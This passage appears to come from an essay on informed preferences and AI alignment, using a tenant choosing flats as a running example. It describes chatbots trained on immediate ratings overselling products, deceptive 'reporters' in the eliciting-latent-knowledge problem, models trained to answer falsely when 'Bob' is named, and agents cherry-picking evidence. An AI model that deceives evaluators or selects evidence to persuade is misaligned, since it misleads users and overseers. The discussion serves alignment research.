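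In the simplest cases, these accounts make a small change to the formula for perceived value. The agent replaces the tenant's belief B(s|o) with the belief of someone who has the facts, and keeps her utilities u(s) the same. Flat A's value then falls from 8.4 to 2, and flat B's stays at 7.

The best-known objections concern cases in which giving a person information also changes their utilities. David Sobel argued in 1994 that some facts about a life can only be learned by living it, and that living one life can make a person unable to appreciate another. One of his examples is the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what other lives are open to her. Nobody can experience that ignorance while remembering life as a city banker. Even someone who lived each life in turn, forgot it before the next, and recovered all the memories at the end might not be able to compare them fairly. Sobel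 also pointed out that a being who knew everything might see our ordinary lives roughly as we see life after a severe brain injury, and might not wish us to go on living.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that giving a person more facts also changes other things about her. Her character and even her limitations affect what she notices and what moves her. Someone who had taken in every possible perspective might have such a different character that her preferences would have no authority over the original person. Perhaps no coherent person could even hold all those perspectives at once.

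Railton's refinement answers part of this objection, because the informed self gives advice rather than choosing for herself, but it doesn't explain why anyone should trust advice from someone with such a different character. A better reply, at least for everyday mistakes, is to require much less information. The tenant needs to learn only how loud the flat is, and reading the record won't change who she is. Sobel's and Rosati's objections still apply to decisions such as whether to have a child or join a religious order, where learning what the life is like may change what a person cares about.

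Another criticism applies even to small corrections. Behavioural economists often treat departures from standard theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) is a critique of this approach, and Thoma discusses Robert Sugden's related complaint that it relies on dubious hidden preferences and a rational agent inside each person. The tenant who reverses her ranking of flats C and E when the wording changes has all the facts either way, so correcting her beliefs can't settle which flat she really prefers. The criticism has less force against the agent with the noise record, who only has to assume that she would rather sleep.

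Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether preferences should be the starting point at all. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, some of which can't be measured on one scale, and that it becomes unclear what aligning an AI system with someone's preferences means once those preferences change or conflict between contexts. If the tenant works out how much a view is worth against a night's sleep only when she has to choose, she has no finished, fully informed ranking for the agent to discover beforehand.

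Their alternative is to align an AI system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and to have the people affected negotiate those standards. The agent would then ask what a good letting agent does, and most people would probably say that he mentions the noise. I find this a persuasive reason to inform her, but the standards still depend on preferences. We expect a good agent to mention the noise and not the colour of the neighbour's curtains because we know what tenants usually care about. The people negotiating the standards would also bring their own mistaken beliefs.

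### Showing people what happened

Informing an evaluator is harder when the relevant facts lie in the future. In their shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues therefore let shoppers see a simulated outcome before rating the chatbot's advice, a method they call hindsight simulation. A second program calculates the outcome from what the shopper bought and what the product is really like, without using the conversation. The chatbot can therefore affect the outcome only by changing what the shopper buys. Even if the program makes errors, the chatbot can't use flattering descriptions to skew them in its favour.

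Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online to test chatbots trained with and without hindsight. Each participant received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a list of products whose features were hidden. They could ask a chatbot about the feature or the price before deciding whether to buy. After a first rating, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product.

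| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings of the two chatbots hardly differ, so a developer who collected only those would see no reason to prefer the second chatbot. First ratings correlated significantly with the true value of people's decisions for the second chatbot, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings.

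The researchers gave participants the requirements to shop for, so the study doesn't show how well hindsight works when people have to discover what they want. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so someone whom the chatbot had talked out of a suitable television never found out. Developers who trained on ratings collected this way would penalise a chatbot for overselling but not for excessive caution.

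The method suits purchases because their outcomes soon become clear. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when the consequences unfold over many stages. It would be hard to show someone how thirty years in a career would turn out before she rates the advice to choose it.

### Changing how evaluators judge

Developers can also influence evaluators by changing the questions or training they give them. A small intervention may be enough, since Dandekar and colleagues shifted people's preferences with a short video of a car driving well or badly. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues used such interventions to make people's answers fit the choice rule a developer assumes.

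They concentrated on two rules for comparing clips. The standard rule favours the clip with more total reward. The other favours the clip with less *regret*, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. A clip of someone buying a lottery ticket and winning has high total reward but also high regret, because buying the ticket was a poor decision.

Participants learned to play a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move and gains points for collecting coins and reaching its destination. They then compared clips of the vehicle. The table shows whether each intervention moved their answers towards the intended rule, compared with a control group.

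| Intervention | People per group | Towards total reward | Towards less regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's score | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the rule, same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the rule, different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or one about good decision-making. Most of the interventions also improved the reward functions that a program learned from the answers. The exception was teaching people to go by total reward in the same game, which made their answers fit the rule better than the control group's but made the reward functions worse. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards under that rule.

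The groups were small, and the statistical tests compared individual answers. Answers from the same person are not independent, so the evidence from nine or ten people is weaker than it appears from the tests. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with", hoping to make them think about expected outcomes, but the only significant effect was an unintended shift towards less regret.

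Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people express their preferences, not what they want. In the experiments, they could check this against the goal they had taught everyone. A developer who asks people about their own values has no such check. He also can't display the true scores, because he is collecting answers to learn them. If he displayed his own estimates and people went along with them, their answers would reflect his estimates, and he might mistake those for what people want.

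### Asking the system itself

Sometimes only the AI system knows what the evaluator needs to know. The judge with the silent log could learn the truth by asking the agent "Did you try to install CUDA?", if the agent answered honestly. In a 2021 report, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center called the problem of getting such honest answers *eliciting latent knowledge*.

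Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through a camera, and a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system predicts what the camera will show, and doing this well probably requires it to represent what happens to the diamond. The researchers want to train a *reporter*, an addition to the system that uses these representations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

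The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it questions to which people know the answers and reward correct answers. Two different reporters would do equally well under this training. One translates what the system represents into plain language, and the other reports what a person looking at the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when people would be wrong, such as when the thief has fooled the camera, which is when people need the reporter most. As with the tenant's choices and the two analysts, more data of the same kind can't distinguish between the two.

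The center held a prize contest in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. It paid for many partial ideas, but none solved the problem in the worst case. Later that year, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to identify what language models represent as true without relying on human answers. They looked for a pattern in a model's activations that assigns probabilities to a statement and its negation that add up to one, as consistent beliefs would. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that many other features meet this condition, and that such methods can pick up the opinion of a character mentioned in the text instead of the truth.

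Results are better when researchers have some answers they can trust. Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in a question. They fitted simple classifiers to the models' activations on questions that mentioned Alice, which the models answered truthfully. On Bob's questions, the models' false answers were less useful for telling true statements from false ones. The best classifier recovered 89% of that loss, and 75% when the questions were harder than those used to fit it.

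This shows that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, and that people can sometimes extract the right answer from that representation. But the researchers had created the errors themselves and knew where to look. The general problem remains open because nobody can guarantee that a classifier trained on questions whose answers people can check will still be accurate on questions whose answers they can't.

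### Informing or manipulating?

Even a truthful informant can mislead by choosing what to show. Suppose the agent has recordings of flat A from 30 nights. In a quiet flat, 80% of nights are quiet, and in a noisy one, 20% are. The tenant thinks flat A is equally likely to be quiet or noisy, and the agent plays her three of the recordings, all from quiet nights.

If he picked the recordings at random, they are strong evidence that the flat is quiet. Each quiet night is four times as likely in a quiet flat as in a noisy one, so the odds rise to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, and she should be about 98% sure. If he always plays the three quietest recordings, she learns almost nothing and should be about 51% sure, because even a noisy flat has at least three quiet nights in 30 about 96% of the time. She can't tell by listening how he chose the recordings, since they are genuine in both cases.

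One way to draw the line is to ask whether her belief would change if she learned how the agent had selected the evidence. It would stay the same if he had picked the nights at random, but drop from 98% to 51% if he had picked the quietest. Picking the quietest nights therefore persuades her only while she doesn't know he did it. The test still allows summaries, so she need not listen to all 30 nights. Three picked at random would all be quiet in fewer than 1% of noisy flats.

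The test is less helpful when the presentation affects what she wants instead of what she believes. "Quiet on six nights" and "loud on 24 nights" describe the same record, but she may feel differently about them even when she knows they are equivalent. David Velleman raised this problem for Brandt's theory in 1988. The same facts can be presented vividly in many ways, which may affect a person's desires differently. Bernheim and Rangel suggest leaving out choices made in situations that confuse or manipulate a person, but anyone applying this rule must already know what counts as manipulation. The agent can at least give her both descriptions and see whether her choice stays the same.

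An adviser should also consider whether the person wants the information. The woman with a 50% chance of carrying the gene for an incurable disease had good reason to refuse a free test, and a doctor who told her the result anyway would be overruling her too. Most people who turn down the experience machine seem to care about more than how their lives feel, and they may well want to hear unwelcome facts, but an adviser can usually ask before telling them.

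It also matters who selects the evidence, because the tenant can rarely check how the agent chose it. If the agent earns more from flat A, the tenant would do better to choose the nights herself or let the landlord of flat B add his own recordings. With hindsight simulation, the developer decides which consequences people see before they rate the advice. A shop that trained a chatbot this way could show buyers the television on the day it arrived and leave out the breakdown a year later, so the chatbot would get good ratings for selling televisions that break.
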